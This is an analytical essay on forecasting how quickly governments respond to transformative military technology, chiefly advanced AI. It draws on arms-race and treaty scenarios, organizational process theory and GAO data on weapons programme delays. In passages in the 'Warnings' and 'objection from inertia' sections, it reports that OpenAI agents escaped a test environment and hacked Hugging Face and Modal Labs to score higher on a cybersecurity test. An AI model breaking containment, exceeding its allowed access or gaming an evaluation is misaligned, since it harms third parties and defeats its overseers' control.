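# Forecasting How Quickly Governments Respond to Transformative Military Technology

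## Two predictions about government speed, and the objection to both

A transformative military technology is one that changes how states fight wars, or which of them can win. Tanks and nuclear weapons are standard examples, and many researchers and officials expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. Governments can respond by acquiring the technology for their own forces, writing rules that restrict it, or both. How long they take used to interest mainly political scientists and military historians. It now also matters to AI forecasters, because they can't predict what powerful AI will do to the world without assuming something about when governments will step in.

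Much of this forecasting concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better at it than anyone. Forecasters often make one of two assumptions about governments. Some expect the United States and China to enter a fast arms race over AI. Others expect governments to regulate it quickly and together, perhaps through a treaty between those two countries. A sceptic can object that both predictions are wrong, although people argue as if one had to be right, because both require large public organizations to change faster than they usually do.

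### A fast arms race

An arms race is a period in which rival states build up their forces unusually fast, each partly because the other is doing so. By this definition, two states that arm quickly for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race, and neither are two companies that compete hard over AI before either of their governments has bought anything.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the prediction most emphatically in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and says it will happen whether or not anyone likes it. In his scenario, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027. Soon afterwards, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions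 of dollars for chips and electricity. He also thinks the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, so the country will need to reshape its forces within years.

He expects the US government to be late and clumsy, and then to move all at once, as it did in March 2020, when within a few weeks the country shut down over Covid and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He also leaves the form of the project open, and says it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A large defence contract might therefore count, which makes the prediction easier to fulfil than its language suggests.

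Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. The story splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Its authors call it a forecast and admit that much of it is guesswork, with their uncertainty growing after 2026. The government moves in it are unusually specific:

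| Date in the scenario | What governments do |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China's leader begins to nationalize AI research and directs most new chips to one secure zone |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon contracts OpenBrain directly, but procurement rules slow the integration |
| February 2027 | The US president declines to nationalize the company; China steals its model; the president authorizes cyberattacks in return |
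| October 2027 | Officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain |
| November 2027 (slowdown ending) | The president uses emergency production powers to move most of five rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain |
| 2028 (both endings) | Both countries waive red tape in special economic zones that build robots and weapons |
| July 2028 (slowdown ending) | The United States and China agree on a treaty |
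| 2029 (race ending) | The two countries agree to end their arms build-up |

The early rows show delay, but the later ones show almost none. In late 2026 the Pentagon cannot quickly absorb a software contract. About eighteen months later, in the race ending, its commanders overcome their discomfort and deploy AI throughout the forces.

Analysts disagree about whether any arms race has begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe an American narrative that the race is already on, and cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That counts against the mid-2026 entry in *AI 2027*, though one entry is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are overall. Paul Scharre, who led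 the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejected the term "arms race" in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He noted that AI accounted for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and he saw militaries competing to learn how to use the technology.

### Quick rules, or a deal

Published forecasts of fast, coordinated regulation are harder to find than forecasts of a race, but the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes such regulation. In it, American and Chinese diplomats fail to reach a deal in December 2027 because neither side wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the means of verification. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. By July, seven months after the failed talks, the two countries have a treaty, which their AI systems negotiated. By August, factories are converting to make chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI.

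In an old snapshot of *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, 19 volunteers put the chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty at 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 and 71% before 2040. Although 35% is less than even odds, it is still high for a treaty between rivals on a technology that both are still developing.

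Many texts that sound like predictions of regulation are proposals. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its central request, a "verified slowdown" between the two countries.

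The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in the same month, is even less of a forecast. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that they were asking for mechanisms, not for a slowdown now. The 2024 commission's call for a Manhattan Project is also a policy request, from the arms-race side of the debate.

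Warnings are a separate category. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked other companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His remark gives no date against which to check it. If governments ignore a proposal or a warning, its author has failed to persuade them but has not made a forecasting error. Only claims about what governments will do, with dates or probabilities attached, can count as evidence of a shared mistake.

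### The objection from inertia

Bureaucratic inertia is the tendency of large public organizations to keep doing what their routines, budgets and careers are built around. The academic basis for the objection is organizational process theory, which treats government action mostly as the output of such routines. Applied to AI, the theory implies that neither a crash weapons programme nor a working treaty will arrive on the schedule that forecasters derive from the technology.

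*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025) argues that the US federal government lags in adopting AI. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the gap was widening. Vaintrob attributes the lag to scarce technical staff, thin budgets, convoluted procurement, old computer systems with high security needs, legal burdens, and incentives that punish officials for failed experiments but barely reward successful ones. Few of these causes are specific to AI, and she expects most to persist by default. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays two years behind falls further behind in capability every year.

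Her evidence is weaker for armed forces than for civilian agencies. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the department that matters most to an arms race was also buying the most AI. However, a military can buy AI without changing how its forces operate. Scharre told Rodriguez that militaries tend to be conservative about such changes because nobody knows what works until there is a war, and he gave the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm for tanks as an example. He expects large swarms of cooperating drones over the next several decades.

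Jedlička (2026) raises a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of AI catastrophe extrapolate technical trends without describing institutions, interests and conflict in enough detail. He is criticising scenarios of gradual human disempowerment, not the two works above. His argument also does not imply that governments will respond slowly, since societies that anticipate a technology may block it or change abruptly.

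Aschenbrenner calls Washington dysfunctional, and Kokotajlo and colleagues include procurement delays in their story, but a critic can fairly object that they count bureaucratic delay against some government actions but not others. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could cope with a rapid advance in AI, partly because pushing safety standards through a bureaucracy takes years. Yet much the same bureaucracy would have to vet the researchers, write the contracts and guard the sites of the project he predicts. He replies that a government works differently when it believes it is at war.

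That reply depends on a shock, and the July 2026 escape looked like a candidate. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported, and OpenAI paused its own model training. One company's pause is not a government response, but it shows how quickly an incident can change what people in charge are willing to do. Vaintrob warns that slow adoption now raises the risk of rushed adoption after a crisis, when agencies would cut corners on testing and security. She thus treats inertia and haste as two stages of one process, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expects.

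The other reply is that AI itself will shorten the delays. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts converting a tenth of American car factories to robot production in February 2028, and is on course to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote that no past conversion of assembly lines has gone so fast. They think this speed is plausible because superintelligent systems would direct every worker by phone and track every part from every supplier.

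This is a serious argument about engineering and logistics, but a weaker one about government. In the scenario, permits and reviews disappear because of a political decision to waive them, and a forecast of government speed has to explain that decision. AI can also speed up a ministry only after the ministry has adopted it, and the objection predicts slow adoption. The argument becomes much stronger if companies do the work and the government merely permits it. Vaintrob allows that the gap might not widen if adoption became a top national priority or if the government took more direct control of AI development, and the arms-race forecasters expect those conditions to hold.

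### What counts as a response

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "response". Here it means a government's action on a new technology, dated by a named milestone. For weapons there are five useful milestones:

- **Decision:** the government commits itself to acquiring the system.
- **Funding:** the legislature or treasury provides the money.
- **Initial operational capability (IOC):** some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.
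- **Use at scale:** most of the units that could use the system do so.
- **Changed doctrine:** the armed force rewrites its guidance on how to fight, to take account of the system.

For rules there are four:

- **Proposal:** someone with standing puts forward a text.
- **Adoption:** a legislature passes the law, or states sign the treaty.
- **Entry into force:** the rule becomes legally binding.
- **Enforcement:** an authority checks compliance and acts on violations.

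In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, the American government looks fast or slow depending on the milestone. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 promptly led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but serious money was slow to follow, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and a full-scale effort began only in December, more than two years after the letter. The bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, under four years after that effort began and about six after the letter. An optimist about government speed can accurately cite the four years of development, and a sceptic the two years of delay before it.

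Treaty forecasts show the same effect. A separate Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), is about being party to an agreement, which for most treaties requires ratification after signature. In that snapshot the probabilities were 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, far below those for signing. The different milestone is the obvious candidate to explain the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two snapshots date from different times.

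Forecasts of AI itself have this trouble too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. In one expert survey they cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They add that people who share definitions and data still disagree, so clear milestones will not settle every disagreement.

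### Measuring the error

Bias is the average error in one direction across many forecasts, or the mean signed error. If each error is the actual duration minus the forecast duration, then

bias = (sum of all the errors) ÷ (number of forecasts).

Suppose a forecaster predicts that three weapons will reach IOC in 2, 4 and 5 years, and they take 5, 3 and 9. The errors are +3, −1 and +4 years, so the bias is 6 ÷ 3 = +2 years. On average, this forecaster expects governments to be two years faster than they are, even though the second weapon arrived earlier than predicted. If the errors had been +3, −3 and 0, the bias would be zero, although two of the three forecasts missed by three years. Errors of this kind are called scatter and need a different remedy. The objection to the arms-race and quick-deal predictions is that both have a positive bias.

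Testing the charge requires a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that set. If 4 of 20 comparable programmes reached IOC within three years, the base rate is 20%. The forecast depends heavily on which class the forecaster chooses. Aschenbrenner reasons from the Manhattan Project and Covid, and Vaintrob from the ordinary adoption of technology by federal agencies. A class made up of famous emergencies is skewed because people remember the warnings that governments acted on better than those they ignored.

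A weapons programme that began in 2018 and had fielded nothing when a researcher closed the data set in 2026 is a censored case. It has lasted at least eight years, and nobody yet knows how much longer it will take. Dropping such cases leaves only the programmes that finished, which makes governments look faster than they are.

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. It lets a researcher use finished and censored cases together, and cumulative forecasts are easier to judge when converted to hazard rates. The signing forecast gave a 1% chance of a treaty before 2025 and 35% before 2030, so the implied hazard over those five years is 1 − (0.65 ÷ 0.99)^(1/5), or about 8% a year. The implied hazard for being party to a treaty is about 4% a year.

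In these terms, the argument about shocks is about how much a crisis raises the hazard rate, and for which milestones. At 8% a year, the chance of a signature within two years is about 15%. If a frightening incident raised the rate to 40%, the chance would be 64%. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can do this for funding, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for IOC or changed doctrine, where money is not the only thing in short supply.

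## Theory: why large organizations respond slowly, and when they do not

A crisis can bring in new money within weeks, but organizations tend to spend it on what they already do. In March 1940 the US Army's chief of staff asked military intelligence to set up a branch to evaluate information. The intelligence division added staff, but at the end of 1941 it was still concentrating on its existing work against spies and subversion. Graham Allison (1968) uses the episode in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* to illustrate how little organizations change when told to. His paper is still the usual starting point for organizational process theory.

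Allison used three models of government behaviour to explain President Kennedy's decision to order a naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, after a spy plane photographed Soviet missiles there. The rational policy model treats a nation as one person choosing the best means to its ends. On this view, the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest, safer than an air strike, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The organizational process model treats the blockade as the output of large organizations following their routines, so an analyst using it looks at how the intelligence agencies found the missiles and which responses the Air Force and Navy knew how to carry out. The bureaucratic politics model treats the blockade as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. Kennedy at first favoured an air strike, and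 gave it up partly because three of his most trusted advisers had united against it.

Allison compares the models to three ways of reading a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player is following a plan. After several games, the observer may suspect that separate organizations each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move.

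The models also imply different speeds. A single rational chooser responds as soon as a new technology changes the costs and benefits, apart from the time needed to build things. Forecasts of an AI arms race or a quick treaty come close to assuming such a chooser. The bargaining model predicts no typical speed, because the outcome depends on who holds which job at the time. Only the organizational process model predicts that responses will generally be slow.

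### Why tomorrow resembles today

No leader can attend to everything, so a government divides its problems among departments and gives each department the power to deal with its share. The people in a department then come to see the world in terms of that share. US Air Force officers in the 1960s won promotion through years of service to the Air Force's mission, worked mainly with one another and heard a great deal about enemy aircraft. Allison thought this made their continual search for new manned bombers predictable. They also guarded the Air Force's position relative to the other services. Its leaders protested against Kennedy's first budget because the Air Force's share of defence spending had fallen, even though its funding rose by about 4%.

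Inside a department, any task that involves hundreds of people depends on standard operating procedures. Like a football team running a rehearsed play, the people involved follow a routine instead of each doing what seems best at the moment. An organization has a limited number of these routines, and its leaders can choose only among them. According to Allison, Tsar Nicholas II could order either full mobilization of the Russian army or none at all in 1914, because the army had no routine for mobilizing part of itself.

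When no routine fits, an organization searches for a new solution first near where the problem appeared, then near its current solution. New programmes are therefore mostly small changes to old ones. Organizations also prepare for a standard scenario rather than estimate uncertain futures. For example, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and the need to support ground troops in Vietnam changed this little.

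From this Allison derives a forecasting rule. If B(t) is what an organization does in year t, then

B(t + 1) ≈ B(t),

so next year's behaviour will differ only marginally from this year's. He applies the rule to budgets, because officials start from last year's figures and adjust them, and he advises caution about any prediction that needs a large shift of money between organizations within a year. The rule covers endings as well as beginnings. Organizations carry on with programmes after the costs have overtaken the benefits, because their members have a stake in them. Inertia should thus delay the end of an arms build-up as well as its start, which is bad news for forecasts of a quick treaty.

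He allows that learning changes routines gradually and that dramatic change follows major crises. An undeniable failure leads outsiders to demand reform, weakens resistance inside the organization and brings in new people committed to change. In calmer times, leaders can disturb an organization much more easily than they can control it. Franklin Roosevelt said that changing anything in the Navy was like "punching a feather bed", because you punched until you were exhausted and the bed looked the same as before.

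The evidence from the Cuban missile crisis varies in strength. On 4 October 1962 an intelligence committee approved a flight over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles didn't take place until 14 October, partly because the Air Force and the CIA were arguing over who should fly it. The Air Force then told Kennedy that it couldn't guarantee the success of a limited strike because the missiles were mobile. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving them took six days, and the limited strike became an option again. Allison also suspects that the Navy didn't carry out Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba, but he infers this from ship positions and admits that his account is somewhat speculative. These delays all lasted days. They show that routines limit a leader's choices in a crisis, but not how long an armed force needs to adopt a new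 kind of weapon.

### Forecasting Soviet forces at RAND

Evidence about longer periods came from two RAND analysts, Andrew Marshall and Joseph Loftus, who had tried to improve forecasts of the Soviet armed forces. Other analysts usually assumed that the Soviet Union had a doctrine and a set of objectives, and deduced the forces it would build from these. An analyst who used this method to predict where the Soviet Union would base its bombers could work out the ideal sites and still predict badly, because he hadn't asked why the existing bases were where they were. An air force inherits most of its airfields and seldom abandons one just because a better site exists.

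Marshall and Loftus instead studied the history of Soviet military organizations and how they divided their budgets. They traced Soviet forces from 1946 to 1961 and reported in July 1963 that these had evolved through decisions inside a bureaucracy, according to *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a biography of Marshall up to 1973. Marshall took many of his ideas from research on business firms. Herbert Simon and James March had argued that organizations "satisfice", meaning they accept an option that is good enough rather than keep looking for the best one. In 1965 Marshall discussed this work with scholars at Harvard, and a group there began to meet every second Saturday to consider how bureaucracy affects policy. Allison, then a doctoral student, wrote up the discussions and later called Marshall the main intellectual force behind the organizational process model.

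Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, explains why a major power can respond slowly even when nobody resists change. It can redirect only a small part of its military budget in any one year, because existing programmes, manpower and overheads take up the rest. Marshall gives no figure, but suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a constant budget is free each year. A new technology that starts with 1% of the budget, wins a fifth of the free money every year and keeps what it wins would reach 10% after nine years. If it won all the free money, it would pass 10% in two. In this example, a forecaster who understood the technology but not the competition for free money could be wrong by seven years.

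Marshall thought such commitments largely determine a country's forces for about four to five years. Forecasting further ahead requires understanding how the military bureaucracy makes decisions, and he admitted that nobody yet understood this well enough. The theory is therefore more useful for challenging a prediction for 2028 than one for 2040.

RAND's SAFE game, in which players planned the forces of two opposing sides over a series of years, was also something close to an experiment. Even when the rules limited how they could divide their budgets, players scrapped ineffective systems and brought in new ones faster than real armed forces did. They also spent more on research and procurement, and less on manpower and upkeep. Anyone who predicted real forces from the players' choices would make the error that the sceptic in the AI debate accuses forecasters of, which is to work out what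 a government ought to do and then predict that it will do it. However, Marshall describes the pattern without numbers, and the players may simply have been trying to design good forces.

One of his observations does not fit the theory well. The most revolutionary changes in Soviet forces after 1945 began under Stalin, when the Soviet Union started its atomic weapons and missile programmes and put new emphasis on air defence. Doctrine in the military journals stagnated during those years. In the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the Soviet military discussed doctrine at length, but its forces barely changed. Evidently a dictator could redirect a military bureaucracy, at least enough to start programmes. The contrast also suggests that lively debate about a technology is weak evidence that an armed force is about to adopt it.

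### Late reactions to a rival

If armed forces change this slowly, they can't react promptly to each other either. In September 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave a speech based on the action-reaction model, the view that each side arms mainly in response to the other. *Arms interactions and arms control* (1968), a RAND paper by the economist James Schlesinger, disputed this. Schlesinger thought the historical record did not show governments to be as sensitive to their rivals' decisions as McNamara supposed. He blamed entrenched bureaucratic interests and limited budgets for "the slowness of arms responses, the lost opportunities, and the perseverance of vulnerabilities".

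The Soviet Union was his main example. Its Ground Forces controlled its strategic missiles until 1960 and had little interest in striking the United States. A separate, powerful service ran air defence. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* reports that the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. During that period, American intelligence was predicting a missile gap that never appeared.

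Marshall had noticed that reactions, when they came, were often imitations. If a rival bought more bombers, American planners were more inclined to buy bombers than to strengthen air defences. He thought matching the rival's forces spared planners an uncertain calculation about who would win a war. Buying more bombers is also easy for a service that already flies them. A reaction to a wholly new kind of weapon, which no service yet regards as its own, should take longer.

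The later Soviet build-up is harder to reconcile with Schlesinger's picture. The United States had capped its forces at 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 on submarines. Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, reports that the Soviet Union overtook the American land-based force in 1969 and had 1,572 land-based and 815 submarine missiles by 1975. He traces the Soviet commitment to intercontinental weapons to the Cuban crisis of 1962, so catching up on land took about seven years. He also quotes a senior Russian official who attributed the build-up to competition inside the Soviet defence industry. Both explanations could be right, since the crisis may have started the build-up and the industry may have kept it going after the Americans stopped.

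Balzer admires Schlesinger and wants American strategists to learn from him, but concedes that technology also held the Soviet Union back. Its first intercontinental missile was a poor weapon, and its industry was weaker than the American one. Organizational habits therefore explain only part of the delay. The build-up also shows how a forecaster can expect too little. In 1965 McNamara said that the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race. Allison's rule doesn't specify whether the number of missiles or the rate of construction persists. A forecaster who applied it to the number of Soviet missiles in place in 1965 would have made a similar mistake, while one who applied it to the rate of construction a few years later would have done much better.

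### Fear or promotion

Allison's exception for crises leaves open how fast an armed force can change once its government is frightened. The American political scientists Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen gave different answers. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces left to themselves tend to keep their doctrine, and that civilian leaders intervene when a foreign threat grows, often with the help of dissenting officers. In his best-known example, the Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but in the later 1930s ministers who feared German bombing pushed it to prioritise fighters, in time for the Battle of Britain in 1940.

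Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that civilians can achieve this from outside. He argued that in peacetime an armed force adopts a new way of fighting when respected senior officers create a career path that allows younger officers who practise it to win promotion. The change is complete only when those officers reach high rank. The US Navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and in 1926 Congress required that aviators command its aircraft carriers. Carriers replaced battleships as the fleet's main striking force only in the early 1940s, about twenty years after the bureau opened.

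Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Rosen pointed out that the Royal Air Force had built on an air defence system from the First World War, so radar fitted into an existing way of directing fighters. The response took about five years if counted from the first British demonstration of radar in 1935, but more than twenty if counted from the earlier system.

The two theories differ on when doctrine is likely to change. On Posen's view, the hazard rate for a change in doctrine is low in quiet years and jumps when a threat appears. With invented rates of 3% a year in quiet times and 20% under threat, the chance of change within five years would be 14% without a threat and 67% with one. On Rosen's view, the hazard rate stays near zero for a long time after the new career path opens, and rises when the first officers who followed it approach the top ranks. An officer who joins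 at 22 and becomes a general at 47 needs 25 years, so a service that created a career in AI-directed warfare in 2026 would change its doctrine around 2050. On Posen's view, a government that felt threatened could make that change in the early 2030s.

Rosen's estimate that change takes a generation applies to new ways of fighting in peacetime. He treated wartime innovation and the development of new weapons separately. His theory is compatible with enormous AI contracts by 2028, but it is much harder to reconcile with the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which commanders deploy AI throughout the armed forces in 2028.

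### Objections and replies

Stephen Krasner objected, in "Are Bureaucracies Important?" (1972), that this kind of theory underrates leaders. A president appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice to hear and can overrule any organization on a matter he cares about, so routines govern mainly the matters he neglects. If Krasner is right, inertia will be a poor guide to AI policy as soon as presidents make AI a priority. Defenders of the theory can reply that overruling an organization works better for a single decision than for the thousands of actions that carry it out. For example, the Navy rejected the F-111B even though McNamara, an unusually forceful defense secretary, had pressed the aircraft on it. The civilian experts in the Cuban crisis did correct the Air Force's estimate within about a week, but they were correcting a plan that the Air Force already had the planes and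 pilots to carry out.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in "Rethinking Allison's Models" (1992) that routines don't necessarily make behaviour rigid, because simple routines can combine to produce complex and well-adapted behaviour. A chess program consists of routines, and it plays better than any human. An armed force can even have a routine for changing, such as a yearly test of new equipment by one of its units. Bendor and Hammond's objection to Allison's logic seems correct. Allison himself called his propositions loosely formulated tendencies that need hedges such as "other things being equal", and he noted that few people had studied how government organizations behave. The rule that tomorrow resembles today may still forecast well, but a forecaster who uses it is relying on its track record, and so has to check how long past responses took.

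The theory can also explain almost any outcome after the fact, because a slow response can be attributed to inertia and a quick one to a crisis. Researchers can also choose what to treat as an organization. *Organizational and Bureaucratic Politics in Soviet Defense Decisionmaking* (Lepingwell, 1988) uses a model of the Soviet air defence forces in which the General Staff acts as a single unit. This may be a sensible simplification, but Allison criticized a similar assumption about whole governments.

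Allison did make a forecast, about when North Vietnam would surrender. The rational policy model implied that it would surrender once the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits. The organizational process model implied a later date, because military reports would understate the costs, and the bureaucratic politics model implied that power would first have to shift among the leaders. North Vietnam never surrendered. American forces left in 1973, and the North won the war in 1975. Allison had applied all three models to a question that assumed North Vietnam would surrender. People who argue about whether an American-Chinese AI treaty will come in 2028 or 2038 risk making the same mistake.

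To answer the charge of hindsight, supporters of the theory would have to name the milestone and the date in advance, and define a threat independently of the response, for example as an attack, a lost war or a rival's successful test of a new weapon. A frightening event that produced no change would then count against the theory, whereas a looser definition would let them say it hadn't been a real crisis.

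### Predictions that could fail

In this form, the theory makes predictions that could prove wrong. Without a threat, a new technology should take little money from older programmes in any single year, and armed forces should need many years between deciding to adopt it and using it at scale. Statisticians have found sudden jumps in government budgets, and these will count against the theory unless crises or changes of leadership explain most of them.

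Armed forces are likely to adopt a tool faster if it fits their existing routines. Software that sorts images for an intelligence staff barely changes the staff's mission, careers or chain of command. Cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft threaten the careers of pilots, whose support the air force needs to adopt the drones. If the two systems cost about the same and work equally well, the software should be in wide use years earlier. Michael Horowitz's later adoption-capacity theory uses a similar idea to explain which states adopt an innovation. If tools that require major organizational change spread as fast as tools of similar cost that don't, this part of the theory is wrong.

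A direct threat should shorten the wait for some milestones more than others. A small number of people can decide on a weapon and fund it, so those steps should speed up most. IOC also requires trained crews and people who can maintain the system, and changing doctrine requires officers to give up a way of fighting they have built their careers on. Posen would expect a serious threat to change doctrine within a few years, while Rosen would expect that only if the new career path already existed. The general theory would still mostly hold if both were wrong about doctrine. But if threatened states don't field comparable weapons sooner than safe ones do, the theory can't explain why some governments moved fast.

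## Records of weapons programs: how long delivery takes

The US Department of Defense records when its large weapons programmes start and when they reach initial operational capability (IOC), so researchers can measure how long delivery takes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the most expensive programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 programmes with a combined planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Seventy-five are major programmes, a legal category that generally starts at $1 billion for research and development or $4.5 billion for procurement. Another 23 use a faster procedure called the middle tier, and six had not formally begun.

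For each major programme, the auditors counted the months from its official start to IOC, mostly using reports that the programmes filed in September 2025. The 43 that had reached IOC took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to take 149 months, almost twelve and a half years. The remaining 15 had no date or a classified one. GAO's headline figure of over 12 years appears to describe only the 17 unfinished programmes, because the average for all 60 with dates is lower:

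(43 × 132 + 17 × 149) ÷ 60 ≈ 137 months, or about 11.4 years.

### What the averages leave out

The figure for unfinished programmes is probably too low, because it relies on planned dates. Among the 32 programmes that GAO examined most closely, two had officially delayed IOC by about a year or more since the previous report. Eight others had postponed tests or production decisions that come before IOC without changing their IOC dates. The Navy had delayed IOC for its Columbia-class submarine by six months, although the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Six programmes had no IOC date, mostly because long delays had forced them to draw up new schedules, so the average excludes them.

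The average also excludes cancelled programmes. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, a light armoured vehicle with a large gun, after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years, and was still reviewing whether those two would be of any use. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Space Force terminated OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. OCX never worked well enough to use, so it has no cycle time to include in the average.

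Whether forecasters should count cancelled programmes depends on the question they are asking. A programme cancelled because the technology failed is little evidence of how long a feasible one takes, as Tate (2016) points out in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. But it helps show how long an armed force may wait for something it wants. By Tate's account, the Marine Corps had been trying since 1995 to acquire a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier, and in 2016 it did not expect to field one before 2025. Anyone who counted only the latest programme would miss most of those thirty years. A forecaster who wants to know when the United States will have a new AI weapon should therefore include cancelled programmes and treat a replacement programme as a continuation of the one before.

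Other features of the sample make the averages overstate how long the military needs to deliver a weapon. GAO looks only at the largest unclassified projects, and Tate found that the programmes with the biggest procurement budgets have been taking longer. Cheap weapons such as the LUCAS attack drone fall outside the sample. Slow programmes are also overrepresented in a list of those under way in a given year, because they stay on it for longer. Suppose the Pentagon starts one 4-year programme and one 12-year programme every year. The average programme it starts takes 8 years, but at any moment 4 short programmes and 12 long ones are under way, and their average is (4 × 4 + 12 × 12) ÷ 16 = 10 years.

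### The five-year pathway

Congress has already tried to create a faster route, the middle tier, which it authorized in the defence act for 2016. A programme on this route can skip some of the usual steps if it is meant to produce a prototype or field a system within five years. The Pentagon has put some of its most expensive projects on this route, and the 23 in GAO's 2026 review together have a planned cost of at least $49 billion.

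Many weapons programmes that entered the Pentagon's middle tier acquisition pathway were not ready for its five-year schedule. Engineers rate technologies on a nine-point readiness scale, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) generally considers one mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Of the 40 programmes that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 were still on the pathway, and seven of the eight had not yet matured their technologies. GAO sees growing evidence that the pathway does not deliver usable weapons faster.

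The five years also cover only the current stage of a programme. The programme to give the B-52 bomber new engines began on the middle tier, moved to the ordinary procedure, and is now expected to reach IOC 14 years after it started. The Army put its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle on the pathway in 2018, but the five-year clock started in 2021, when the Army first committed money. It did not identify the vehicle's critical technologies until seven years after putting it on the pathway. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a weapon in a "rapid" programme will reach troops within five years.

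The F-15EX fighter did go from entry to full-rate production within five years. It began with mature technology, since it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. This supports GAO's recommendation, which the Pentagon accepted, that rapid programmes should start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. It also means the route works best for weapons that are not very new.

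The middle tier may still save time. The services chose which programmes to put on it, and they may have chosen difficult ones that would have taken even longer under the ordinary procedure. GAO's figures do not allow a comparison of similar weapons on the two routes, which would be a fairer test.

Buying a large number of devices does not guarantee IOC either. Since 2018 the Army has made three attempts at an augmented-reality headset for infantry, based at first on Microsoft's HoloLens. It bought nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and will mostly go into storage. The response would have seemed fast if it had been dated by funding or deliveries.

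### Promised dates and actual dates

Forecasters often start from the date that officials announce, so it helps to know how far off such dates usually are. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), based on work done at RAND in 1959, compared early estimates with later results for 22 American aircraft and missiles. Marshall and Meckling had usable dates for ten. All ten became operational late, by two years on average, with delays ranging from about four months to five years. Development took 1.5 times as long as predicted on average, with a range from 1.1 to 2.5. Marshall and Meckling concluded that development commonly takes a third to a half longer than planned.

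If officials promise a weapon in 8 years, the rule gives

8 × 4/3 ≈ 10.7 years, and 8 × 3/2 = 12 years.

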